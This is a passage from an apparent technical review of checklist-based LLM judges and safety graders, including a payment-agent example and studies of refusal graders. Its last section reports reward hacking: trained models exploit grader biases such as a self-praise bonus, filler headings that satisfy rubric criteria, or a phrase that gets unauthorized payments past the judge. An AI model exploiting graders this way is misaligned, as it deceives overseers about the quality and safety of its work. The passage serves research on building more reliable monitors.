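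The implicit version gave the strongest results overall. On HealthBench, it scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on 1-to-10 ratings made without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights gave more control but could be "brittle". One reason may be that an answer can fully offset missing an essential criterion by meeting one important and one optional criterion, so the weights don't make essential criteria mandatory. A judge that reads the "essential" label can treat that criterion differently.

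The judge also saw all the criteria together in one version and separately in the other, so the experiment doesn't show that the judge's weighing was responsible. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar result from its medical training experiment. Scoring the whole list at once recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness, slightly more than the strict groups did.

For a safety evaluator, the disadvantage is that nobody can check the rule. A reviewer may see a failed authorization check and a score of 8 but have no way to find out why the failure didn't lower the score. The company could avoid this by having the judge weigh the less important questions while code applies the strict ones.

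### Learning the rule from labelled cases

A rule can also be learned from cases people have already judged. Nguyen and Ghose (2026), in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, had four language models answer yes/no checklists about summaries of documents. They then trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict the average human rating from the answers. Each model answered every checklist five times, so the training data also showed how answers to the same question varied.

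Agreement between models rose from 0.84 with ordinary prompts to 0.96, where 1 means identical scores. The learned rule also came closest to the human ratings on all four qualities tested. Scoring by the share of "yes" answers did worse than an ordinary prompt on coherence. A standard attribution method showed which questions had most affected a score, so the learned rule still gave reviewers something to inspect.

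The learned rule had an advantage over the alternatives because it was trained on human ratings of other summaries from the same dataset. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how the raters used the scale. The gain in agreement between the judges may also be partly an artefact, because an uncertain model tends to predict scores near the average. This brings the judges' scores closer together whether or not they are right, and the measure of agreement doesn't correct for it. Nguyen and Ghose tested only one dataset and plan to extend the work.

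When violations are rare, the choice of training cases and penalties matters as much as the learning method. Suppose the company labels a representative sample in which 1% of logs are unsafe, with the violations spread evenly over the ten requirements. Given the error rates used earlier, only 1.9% of the logs that fail the authorization check alone are unsafe. A rule trained to make as few mistakes as possible will clear these logs unless training penalizes a miss at least 52 times as heavily as a false alarm. If half the labelled logs are unsafe, the share rises to 65% and the learned rule flags logs with that same pattern of answers.

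The company would also need many labels. Ten yes/no answers can form 1,024 combinations, and 10,000 representative logs would contain only about ten violations of each requirement. It would be safer to keep the checks for serious violations strict and use the labels to decide how to treat the other checks.

### Writing the rule as a graph

Many rubrics describe how their criteria should interact, for example by limiting the score of any response that contains a dangerous error. A judge given such a rule may miss it or apply it at the wrong point. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate the rubric into a graph before the model is given any responses. Some nodes hold the judge's answers, while others convert them, combine them or apply a limit or veto. Ordinary code then follows the graph in a fixed order and records each step.

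Chen, Mu and colleagues compared the graphs with a plain weighted sum of the same answers on four datasets of responses rated from 1 to 5. The graphs gave the exact reference rating more often, by 0.36 to 5.79 percentage points. The largest gain was on questions from TruthfulQA, where exact matches rose from 44.3% to 50.1%. Since the answers were the same, the gain had to come from how the two methods combined them or rounded the result to a whole number. But on two of the datasets, the weighted sum was within one point of the reference more often.

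A program checks that each graph can run, but nobody checks that it matches the rubric, so a veto connected to the wrong question would pass. In a safety evaluator, a person should read the graph and test it on answers that each contain one serious failure. This is easier when all logs share one checklist than in the experiments, where the model wrote a new graph for every case.

Graphs can also represent criteria that depend on one another, as account confirmation depends on authorization. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph of these dependencies to adjust the judge's scores before combining them in a weighted sum.

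It is uncertain how much these methods help on ordinary cases. *From Structure to Validity* reports that, with the criteria and answers held fixed, neither weighting the answers nor combining them hierarchically improved accuracy consistently. One weighting scheme added only 0.27 percentage points. The choice of questions seems to matter more for average accuracy. But the rules in the payment example disagree mainly about logs with a single failed check, so on a benchmark with few such cases, a rule that clears an unauthorized payment will score about the same as one that stops it.

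## Testing checklists and rubrics against a single overall judgment

A checklist takes more work and compute to build and run than a prompt that asks one model whether a log is safe, so it ought to give better verdicts. Most tests of this use summaries and chatbot replies rather than safety logs. Some measure whether several judges agree with each other when they use the same checklist, and others measure whether a judge agrees with human labels, which stand in for the truth. A checklist can greatly improve agreement between judges while barely changing their agreement with the human labels.

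### Agreement with other judges and with people

Lee and colleagues tested one checklist method, CheckEval, with 12 judging models on summaries and conversational replies that people had already rated. For each quality, such as coherence or relevance, the model answered about 25 yes/no questions, and the score was the share of "yes" answers. In the main baseline, G-Eval, the model gives each quality a single rating, from 1 to 5 for summaries.

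On the summaries, agreement among the 12 judges (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.09 when they gave ratings to 0.48 when they used checklists. Their average correlation with the human ratings rose only from 0.40 to 0.48. Much of that gain came from three models that had done badly with ratings, including GPT-4o, which went from 0.32 to 0.50. For the other nine, the average rose from 0.45 to 0.49.

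The gain in agreement also comes partly from a change in what the judges have to agree on. They seem to be compared on single yes/no answers with the checklist and on five-point ratings with G-Eval. When Lee and colleagues converted the ratings to yes/no, the difference in agreement shrank but remained large. Still, a safety evaluator needs judges to agree on the verdict as well as on the separate answers.

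Three people also answered the checklist for 20 of the summaries. Their scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.73 with those of three large models, but at only 0.69 with the original human ratings. Even a model that answered every question as these people did would not have reproduced the ratings. Either the questions leave something out or the raters used other criteria.

CheckEval is fairly cheap because the judge answers many questions in one call. Scoring 1,600 summaries cost about $22 with GPT-4o and $1.30 with GPT-4o mini. Lee and colleagues also spent more on G-Eval by averaging three ratings, but its correlation with the human ratings hardly changed.

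People wrote CheckEval's first questions, and it used the same list for every summary. In TICK, which Cook and colleagues proposed in 2024, a model writes a new checklist for each instruction. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) credit TICK with improving the correlation between model and human judgments, and then test such checklists more widely. They had GPT-4o write six kinds of checklist, most of which averaged about five questions. One kind used TICK's own prompt without its examples. The judges were GPT-4o and seven smaller open models. The paper compares each judge's agreement with human labels when it used a checklist and when it simply gave its reasons and then its verdict.

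On 885 pairs of responses, where the judge had to pick the better one, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. For GPT-4o, one of the checklists gave the worst results. On 250 single responses rated from 1 to 5, using no checklist was neither best nor worst for any judge. TICK's prompt gave the best results on the pairs for three judges and the worst on single responses for another judge. No kind of checklist was best throughout, and the best result out of six is partly due to luck.

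Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using a checklist only when ten judgments without one had been inconsistent. This significantly improved accuracy on the pairs in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist, including all six for GPT-4o, but in none of the 48 on single responses. The method doesn't save much work, since the judge must first assess every case ten times without the checklist. It would also never apply the checklist to a violation that the judge consistently misses.

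Some of the disagreement between checklists and human ratings may come from the ratings. Furuhashi and colleagues removed questions one at a time to find those that pulled a small judge's scores away from the human ratings. They then read 204 of the questions that did this most and found 87% of them usable. Many matched criteria that people had written for the same task. The people who rated single responses also agreed poorly with each other (correlations of 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones), which limits how closely a checklist can match their ratings.

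The opposite problem is that judges may agree well with each other but poorly with people. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges agreed with each other more than with human labels on all seven of their datasets with graded criteria. For ratings of assistant replies, agreement was 0.66 between the judges and 0.31 with the human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rule that gave fixed ratings without reading the replies would have matched 60% of those labels, more than the classifier Jev or any of the three language models did. Tests of a checklist should include a rule like this as a baseline.

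### A direct comparison of accuracy

In *SESSE*, Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026) compared each model's answers to sub-questions with its overall judgment of the same cases. The task was to pick the better of two responses in RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 labelled pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. They first had each model make an overall judgment on each of 1,985 pairs and collected its errors. From these errors, the model wrote sub-questions of the form "if this condition applies, which response is better in this respect?" They sorted the questions into 25 groups. For a new pair, the model chose the relevant groups and answered each question with A, B or "not applicable". The majority of the A and B votes decided the result. The baseline was one call in which the model reasoned briefly and picked a response.

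The first two columns of results come from the pairs on which the sub-questions produced a decision. The last two include the tied pairs, with a tie counted as half right:

| Judge | Tied pairs | Overall judgment | Sub-questions | Overall judgment, all pairs | Sub-questions, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.5% | 94.5% | 93.3% | 93.6% | 91.8% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 2.6% | 88.0% | 82.0% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
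| Qwen2-VL-7B | 21.3% | 69.8% | 66.3% | 69.1% | 62.8% |

On the decided pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no statistically significant gap between sub-questions and an overall judgment, while the two weaker models did significantly worse with sub-questions. This contradicts the expectation that weak judges gain most from simpler questions. Leaving out the ties also favours the sub-questions, because the overall judgment was right on 67% to 70% of the ties. The sub-questions were also derived from errors on almost 2,000 labelled pairs, which gave them another advantage over the overall judgment, which was made without those labels.

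With ten questions per group, the method takes about 282 calls per pair, while the overall judgment takes one. Gemini 2.5 Flash needed only two questions per group to reach the accuracy in the table, which should bring the number well below 100. Even that many calls are hard to justify with no gain in accuracy, unless somebody uses the written answers. A reviewer can check a single vote, and ties can mark cases that a person should review. Gemini's overall accuracy was 94.5% on decided pairs but only 69.5% on tied ones.

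The weakest judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, was limited by how well it answered questions, not by the questions it wrote. Its best accuracy was 66.3% whether it answered its own questions or ones written by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

On safety, the averages hide large changes in both directions. On prompts that a chatbot should refuse, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 91.5% with sub-questions. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, splitting lowered accuracy by a relative 27%, because the judge applied safety questions to requests that didn't need them. These are small subsets of the 1,000 test pairs, but more safety questions meant fewer misses and more false alarms. We would expect that pattern from the all-must-pass rule, although a majority made the decision here.

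Accuracy also fell on reasoning and code. Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef attribute this to properties that only show up when somebody runs the whole thing, such as whether a program compiles or a derivation is correct. A judge can approve each line of a proof and overlook that the last line doesn't follow. In the payment case, asking whether each transfer was below the limit won't reveal that twenty transfers together exceeded the monthly budget, but code that adds them up will.

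These results concern particular ways of splitting. Zhang found earlier that splitting the reference did better than an overall rubric, but splitting the candidate answer could do worse on the same questions.

### What one score can hide

Two judging models with nearly the same accuracy on a company's checklist may still be very different to work with. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested judging models in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, using 24 investment-banking tasks for which an agent had produced spreadsheets, slides and other files. Each task had a rubric of 67 to 128 yes/no criteria. Two bankers answered all 2,464 criteria, agreeing on 92.1%, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. The study measures the models' agreement with these labels on each criterion and includes no overall judgment.

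Its main score is F1 for unmet criteria, which falls with both misses and false alarms. Dücker and colleagues' own system, Gandalf, is an agent that opens the files and decides for itself what to check. When they replaced its model, Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-6.1-Sol, F1 changed by only −0.015, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.044 to 0.013. But the new model wrongly accepted 92 fewer criteria in each run over the tasks and wrongly rejected 155 more. The next table converts the counts into rates, and then applies those rates to a ten-question checklist on which every check must pass, assuming independent errors:

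| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.864 | 0.849 |
| Unmet criteria accepted (β) | 13.8% | 2.7% |
| Met criteria rejected (α) | 6.8% | 16.3% |
| Safe logs flagged by ten checks | 51% | 83% |
| Logs with one violation cleared by ten checks | 7.3% | 0.5% |
| Cost per run over the 24 tasks | $9.81 | $19.83 |

The two models have equivalent F1 scores, but on the payment checklist one would clear about 14 times as many violations as the other, which would flag five of every six safe logs.

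F1 can also give a useless judge a respectable score. In a second set of tasks, which involved calendars, bookings and messages, 59.6% of criteria were unmet. A judge that marked every criterion as unmet would have an F1 of 0.747 there, the same as one of the real systems tested.

In the study, asking questions separately was also expensive when the material was long. With Gemini 3 Flash, grading up to 64 criteria in one session cost $9.87 per run and gave an F1 of 0.858. With 16 per session, the cost rose to $25.72 and F1 to 0.880. With four, the cost rose to $71.85, but F1 fell slightly to 0.870. Another system, AutoRubric, sends the agent's complete record again for every criterion. A single task cost $189 with GPT-5.4, and Dücker and colleagues stopped the test.

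A company without labels may be tempted to use statistics that don't need them, such as those from classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Zhu (2026) tested three of these statistics in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions from prepared statements and gave each question a checklist of ten claims, so the correct response to every item was known without human labelling. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and gave usable output for 180 of them, on which it got 4.7% of the items wrong.

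One of the statistics, KR-20, measures how consistently the checklist items rank the answers. It was 0.5223 for Claude's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so it couldn't distinguish this judge from a perfect one. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality, so it mostly describes the test material. Neither of the other two statistics is the probability of a correct pass/fail decision, although both resemble it. Even error-free verdicts scored only 0.54 to 0.68 on the dependability index and 0.75 to 0.85 on Livingston–Lewis accuracy. The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten items as a sample from a larger pool and counts chance differences between samples as error.

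Comparing the verdicts with the known answers was far more informative. Claude accepted 10.4% of the absent claims and rejected 0.1% of the present ones. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a designer would know which items to rewrite first. Errors also occurred together in the same answer more often than they would if they were independent.

Zhu did not use the all-must-pass rule, but the data show how it would have performed. Claude judged nine answers to contain all ten claims, but only six answers in total did. At least a third of the answers that passed would therefore have passed wrongly, even though the error rate per item was below 5%. Complete answers were rare in this material, whereas at a company whose logs are mostly safe, most logs should pass.

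### A test for the payment checklist

To test whether its checklist beats an overall judgment, the payment company first needs labels for both the overall verdict and each of the ten questions. Two people who know the payment rules read each test log and decide whether it is safe before they see the questions, so that the list doesn't shape their verdicts. Then they answer the questions. If they call a log unsafe but it passes all ten checks, the checklist is missing something, and if they call a log safe but it fails a check, that check includes a requirement that safety doesn't depend on. A third person should settle disagreements. The bankers disagreed on about 8% of criteria, and labels with that many errors would be useless for measuring a miss rate of 1%.

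If only 1% of real logs are unsafe, finding 300 unsafe ones means labelling about 30,000. Planting violations in copies of safe logs, for example by changing an account number or deleting a confirmation, takes much less work. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, planted four kinds of error in written answers: invented facts, reversed logic, overclaiming and omitted qualifications. On a hard subset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate of seven judges overall, at 89.7%, but it picked the better answer only 59.2% of the time when the flaw was an omission. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 80.5% overall and about 70.5% on omissions. A company that chose its judge by overall accuracy would therefore have chosen Sonnet, even though Haiku was better at detecting omissions.

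The planted violations should cover every kind that matters, and someone who hasn't seen the checklist should devise some of them. Otherwise the test can't show which kinds the checklist misses. The test should also include real violations from past incidents, because planted ones may be easier to notice.

The company should also test both methods on the unaltered copy of each log. A checklist that flags 40% of safe logs will flag many of the altered ones whether or not it detects the planted violation. A catch should count only if the check that covers the planted violation fails on the altered log and passes on the original. The overall judge has no separate checks, so its verdict should change from "safe" on the original to "unsafe" on the altered log.

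#### How many unsafe logs

If the true miss rate is $p$, a judge catches all $n$ unsafe logs with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible after a test without misses, at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

No misses in 300 therefore gives an upper limit of about 1%. If the judge misses some logs, the company needs more of them to support the same limit:

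| Misses found | Unsafe logs needed for a limit of 10% | For 5% | For 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

The company must fix the number of logs in advance, because adding logs until the result looks good would invalidate the limit. It should also allow for bad luck, since a judge with a true miss rate of 0.5%, well within the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of catching all 300.

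The limit applies to the mix of violations in the test. If the 300 logs contain 30 violations of each of ten kinds, catching all 30 of one kind shows only that the miss rate for that kind is below about 10%. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If a judge that misreads one copy of a log tends to misread the others, ten altered copies of each of 30 logs are closer to 30 cases than to 300. Zhu's 180 answers came from 13 questions, so Zhu calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions.

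A checklist whose checks each miss 10% of violations can't meet a 1% limit on missed violations, so a test is useful for estimating its miss rate. If the checklist misses 30 of 300 violations, the true rate is probably between 7% and 14%.

#### Misses, false alarms and joint errors

The company should report misses and false alarms separately, for each question and for the verdict. It should send any log without a readable verdict to a person, and count that log as flagged in the test. Zhu's judge returned no usable verdicts for 30 of 210 answers, and counting all of those as errors would raise the error rate per item from 4.7% to 18.3%.

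The company counts joint errors by recording which checks were wrong on each log, then compares the totals with those expected if the checks erred independently. If the checklist flags 25% of safe logs instead of the expected 40%, false alarms from different checks often fall on the same logs. To test whether misses also coincide, the company needs logs with two planted violations, because a log with only one can't show this.

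#### A fair comparison

The overall judge should get the same budget as the checklist. If the checklist takes ten calls, the overall judge could use the same budget for a stronger model, more reasoning, or a prompt that includes the full payment policy. Ten votes from the same model are probably a poor use of the money, since repeated judgments tend to share the same mistakes. The person who writes the overall prompt should also work on it for as long as the checklist's designer worked on the questions, using the same development logs.

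The two methods should also be equally strict. A checklist that flags 40% of safe logs will naturally miss fewer unsafe logs than an overall judge that flags 5%. The company can ask the overall judge for a risk score from 0 to 100. It can then use a separate set of safe logs to choose a threshold at which both methods flag the same share of them, and compare how many unsafe logs each method misses.

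Suppose that, at the same false-alarm rate, the checklist misses 30 of 300 unsafe logs (10%) and the overall judge misses 45 (15%). Six of these logs are missed by both, and only the logs missed by exactly one method help to compare them. The checklist misses 24 of those, and the overall judge misses 39. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time, so the company would need more logs to be sure which is better.

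There may be no need to choose between the checklist and the overall judgment. Flagging a log when either method flags it would miss six of the 300, or 2%. If each method flags 5% of safe logs, the combination flags between 5% and 10%. Using both could be a better use of the budget than adding ten more questions, because the overall judge can notice a violation that nobody thought to put on the list.

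## Safety graders built from yes/no questions

Developers already use graders that split a judgment into yes/no questions to control how chatbots respond to dangerous requests. These graders, like the payment checklist, have to catch harmful answers, but they also have to catch refusals of harmless requests. A chatbot that refused every request would give no harmful answers but would be useless, so the sub-questions must cover both kinds of failure.

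### Scoring a refusal with propositions

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind at OpenAI. They built it because human ratings were hard to control. For example, some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Correcting such a preference often means collecting new ratings, while a written rule takes minutes to edit.

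The grader uses 21 propositions, yes/no statements about a reply such as "it contains a short apology" or "it criticizes the user". Which of these should be true depends on the request. A request for criminal advice calls for a "hard refusal", a user who mentions wanting to self-harm should get a gentler "soft refusal", and a harmless request should get an answer. The ideal hard refusal apologizes briefly, says the chatbot can't help, and adds nothing else. Judging, insulting or threatening the user makes a refusal unacceptable, and disallowed content puts a reply in the worst class.

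A grader model answers "yes" or "no" to each proposition, and the system uses the probability of "yes" instead of the answer itself. To get the probability of a class, it multiplies the probabilities of the propositions that define the class, then divides by the total for all classes. Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb. One reply is "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request", which Mu and colleagues consider ideal. Another also refuses but lectures the user. Here is a simplified version with invented probabilities, five propositions and three classes:

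| | Brief refusal | Lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Apologizes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Says it can't help | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Adds nothing else | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Doesn't judge the user | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Has no disallowed content | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| **Ideal** (all five hold) | 96% | 4% |
| **Unacceptable** (judges the user, but nothing disallowed) | 3% | 95% |
| **Disallowed** | 1% | 1% |

Mu and colleagues tried setting the weights by hand, with 1 for ideal, −1/3 for unacceptable and −1 for disallowed. These weights give the brief refusal a score of 0.93 and the lecture −0.29. In the main version, a program fits the weights, and the total reward is

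$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\phi_i,$$

where each $\phi_i$ is the probability of a proposition or a class, and $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a separate model that has learned only what people find helpful. For every pair in which reply $a$ should beat reply $b$, the program tries to reduce

$$\max\bigl(0,\ 1+R_{\text{total}}(b)-R_{\text{total}}(a)\bigr),$$

which is zero once the better reply leads by at least 1. If the helpfulness model preferred the lecture by 0.5, the brief refusal would lead by only about 0.7, and the program would adjust the weights to widen the gap. The pairs come from a model that wrote four replies of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. People labelled only 518 replies, which Mu and colleagues used to tune the grader's prompts.

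On those labelled replies, the largest grader's accuracy averaged 93.6% across the propositions. It was most accurate on threatening language (99.6%) and least accurate on whether a reply fully complied with the request (82.9%). Its accuracy on disallowed content was 96.9%. Accuracy on new replies may be lower, because the researchers had tuned the prompts on this set.

Fourteen propositions determine the class of a hard refusal. At these accuracies, a grader with independent errors would get all 14 right for only about 41% of replies. Yet the total reward was higher for a worse reply than for the ideal hard refusal in 0.28% of comparisons. Ranking tolerates more errors than a rule that requires all 14 answers to be right, because a wrong answer about an apology changes the score only a little, while a bad reply usually differs from the ideal one in several ways. The test was also easy, because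 Mu and colleagues had used the same grader to filter the generated replies, so replies it graded wrongly would often have dropped out before the test.

They then trained chatbots with the reward and had people evaluate the results on 353 prompts, 283 of them harmless:

| Training data or reward | Replies without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
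| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules gave the best balance, while human ratings gave the safest chatbot. F1 weights both columns equally, but a developer who considers a harmful reply ten times as bad as a needless refusal would choose the human ratings. With smaller graders, safety stayed about the same but the chatbots refused more harmless requests.

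Mu and colleagues observe that models are more accurate when answering narrow questions than when rating a reply against a whole policy. They give no figures for this and did not compare their grader with an overall judgment of the same replies. The version with human ratings learned to give a single overall score, but it learned from different labels.

### Combining probabilities with logical rules

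Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, use written rules instead of fitted weights. Their system checks a chatbot's draft reply and may have the chatbot rewrite it. The sub-questions are "predicates", statements about the request or the reply that may be true or false. The system works as follows:

1. A model reads the request and the draft, and gives its probabilities for answering "True" and "False" to each predicate. Dividing the first by the sum of both gives the predicate's probability.
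2. ProbLog, a programming language that combines logic with probability, calculates how likely each rule is to apply. One rule says that a reply is unsafe if the request seeks help with fraud and the reply explains how to avoid detection. If these have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the rule has a probability of 0.72.
3. If the strongest rule for unsafe replies exceeds 0.5, the system recommends refusing or rewriting. Otherwise it looks at the rules for needless refusals, which combine a harmless request with a refusal. If one of those exceeds 0.5, it recommends answering. If none does, it keeps the draft.
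4. The chatbot writes the final reply based on the recommendation.

Using only the strongest rule prevents false alarms caused by combining several low probabilities. The main version has eight rules for unsafe replies. If each had an independent 0.1 probability of applying, the probability that at least one applied would be 57%, and a system that used this combined figure would reject the draft even though no single rule made it look suspicious. But multiplying probabilities within a rule can cause the opposite error, a missed unsafe reply. If the request and the reply each have a 0.7 probability of being harmful, the rule gets 0.49 and the draft goes through.

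Chatterji and colleagues did compare PL-Guard with a judge that gives its verdict in one step. Both used the same small model, Phi-3 14B, on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous. Another model scored the final replies:

| Method | Unsafe requests that got harmful help | Harmless requests refused or needlessly limited |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 22.0% | 2.0% |
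| Policy added to the prompt | 0% | 33.2% |
| One-step judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful replies than the one-step judge but mishandled 23 more harmless requests. It was therefore stricter, but not clearly more accurate. Chatterji and colleagues did not set the two methods to the same false-alarm rate, and the one-step judge returned only "safe" or "unsafe", with no threshold to adjust. Some of the difference could also come from the rewriting, since the two methods gave the chatbot different instructions.

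More detailed questions helped only slightly. Going from four questions to 16 reduced harmful replies from 2.0% to 0.5% and needless refusals from 16.4% to 14.4%, which amounts to three fewer harmful replies and five fewer needless refusals. A version with 24 questions did no better.

An error in a single probability can change the verdict. When a user asked "How do I blow up a balloon?", the chatbot's draft refused. PL-Guard gave a probability of 0.867 that the draft was a refusal and 0.621 that the context was harmless, so the rule for needless refusals reached 0.54 and the chatbot answered the question. If the probability of a harmless context had been below 0.58, the refusal would have stood.

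In another case, a user asked for someone else's official record, a request XSTest labels unsafe. PL-Guard gave a probability of 0.060 that the request was harmful and 0.107 that the draft contained harmful instructions. Multiplying these gave the rule a probability of 0.006, so the system kept the draft, which told the user which government office to contact. Correcting the first probability to 0.95 would raise the result only to 0.10, and the draft would still pass. PL-Guard flags a draft only when both the request and the reply are rated harmful, so missing either one lets the draft through.

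Chatterji and colleagues suggest adding predicates about other people's records and the user's authorization, which would treat the error as a coverage gap. They also point out that sending someone to the proper office is arguably safe, so the benchmark's label may be wrong. A reviewer can weigh these two explanations because the two low numbers are visible, but shouldn't read the numbers as real frequencies, since nobody has checked that about 6% of requests with a score of 0.06 are harmful.

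### Choosing among four actions

Sometimes a chatbot should neither simply answer a question nor refuse it. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks where the elevator is and attaches a photo showing flames and smoke. Directing the user to the elevator could be deadly, but a refusal doesn't help them get out. A good reply warns them about the fire and explains how to leave safely. If they want to use a fire extinguisher with an illegible label, the chatbot should first find out what type it is.

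The JudiAct system therefore chooses among four actions: allow, warn, review and refuse. "Review" means asking for clarification or checking something before helping. A small model that can read images first writes three short notes independently. One records what the request and image establish, and is written without access to the safety rules. Another states the condition for helping, such as identifying the extinguisher. The third connects the facts to a rule. The same model then rereads the original material with the rules and notes, answers several diagnostic questions, and selects an action.

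JudiAct can ignore a mistaken note because it rereads the original material, whereas PL-Guard's rules receive only the predicate probabilities and can't correct them. But rereading also means that JudiAct's notes may look convincing without having determined the action.

JudiAct's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the four actions, was 75.3 on requests, compared with 43.8 for the same model before training. Nearly all of this gain came from training rather than from splitting the judgment. When He, Cheng and colleagues trained the model to choose only the action, it scored 73.8. On proposed answers, JudiAct scored 71.2 and the action-only version 69.9. JudiAct also learned from diagnostic labels and comparisons between related cases, so the notes may account for only part of its leads of 1.5 and 1.3 points over the action-only version. This comparison tests splitting better than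 the one for PL-Guard because both versions learned from human labels for the same four actions.

The difference was larger on SIUO, a benchmark of images and requests that are harmless separately but risky together. When the guard acted before the chatbot answered, 43.7% of replies were both safe and useful, compared with 37.7% for the action-only version. Both figures were lower than the 47.3% achieved without any guard.

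Many of JudiAct's errors are about how to help rather than whether to help. Its score on requests rises to 88.1 if "allow" and "warn" count as one action and "review" and "refuse" as another. It has more trouble when the risk depends on a combination of facts. In 60 tests, He, Cheng and colleagues combined each of two images with each of two requests, chosen so that changing the request affected the risk differently for each image. JudiAct judged the risk correctly for all four pairs in 19 of the tests, or 32%. A judge whose errors were independent would get that result if it judged each pair correctly 75% of the time.

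*ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite effect in a system that checks a user's message against several written policies and flags it if it violates any of them. The system had an F1 of 80.1 for individual policies but 88.2 for whole messages. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, but as on the payment checklist, some errors on single policies don't change the verdict. The researchers compared the system with other guards on the same messages, but not with a one-step version of itself.

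### Training a model against the grader

A grader's error rates apply to the responses it was tested on, but using its scores as a training reward changes the responses the model writes. In the usual method, a model writes several responses to a prompt, the grader scores them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. A bad response that the grader accepts gets the same reward as a good one.

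Suppose the payment judge passes any unauthorized payment that the agent describes as "agreed by phone" and catches all the others. If 10% of unauthorized payments include this phrase, the judge's miss rate is 10%. Training the agent on the judge's verdicts makes the phrase more common. If every unauthorized payment eventually includes it, the miss rate rises to 100%, although the judge hasn't changed.

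Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias and random noise. The noise tends to average out over many responses, but the bias rewards the same thing every time. They tested the effect of bias by adding a known one to a judge that scored responses with a rubric. In one version, responses that praised themselves earned a bonus.

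The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478 of training. It started sooner when the rewarded feature had tended to appear in good responses early on. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without the added bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

Ordinary graders have biases that nobody planted. Mahmoud and colleagues, whose work on incomplete rubrics came up earlier, also measured errors in the grading itself. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to get credit. They counted a credit as wrong if three stronger judges all rejected it:

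| Grader used for training | Subject | Criteria wrongly accepted before training | New credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in training, most of the new credit the model earned from the weaker grader was given by mistake. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many of these errors. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions throughout, so training made existing errors more frequent without creating new kinds. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

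Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar pattern in a larger model. GPT-4o mini provided the training reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently graded the model's answers to other medical questions. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. GPT-4o mini's errors almost always favoured the trained model. It rejected at most 3.1% of the criteria that Claude accepted, but in the later medical tests it accepted around 40% of those that Claude rejected. The model had learned to fill its answers with headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content.

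Such tricks work because the same criteria apply at every training step, and some criteria are so general that one trick works on many prompts. Yang and colleagues therefore left out a random part of each rubric at every step. Leaving out about half raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and Claude's science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

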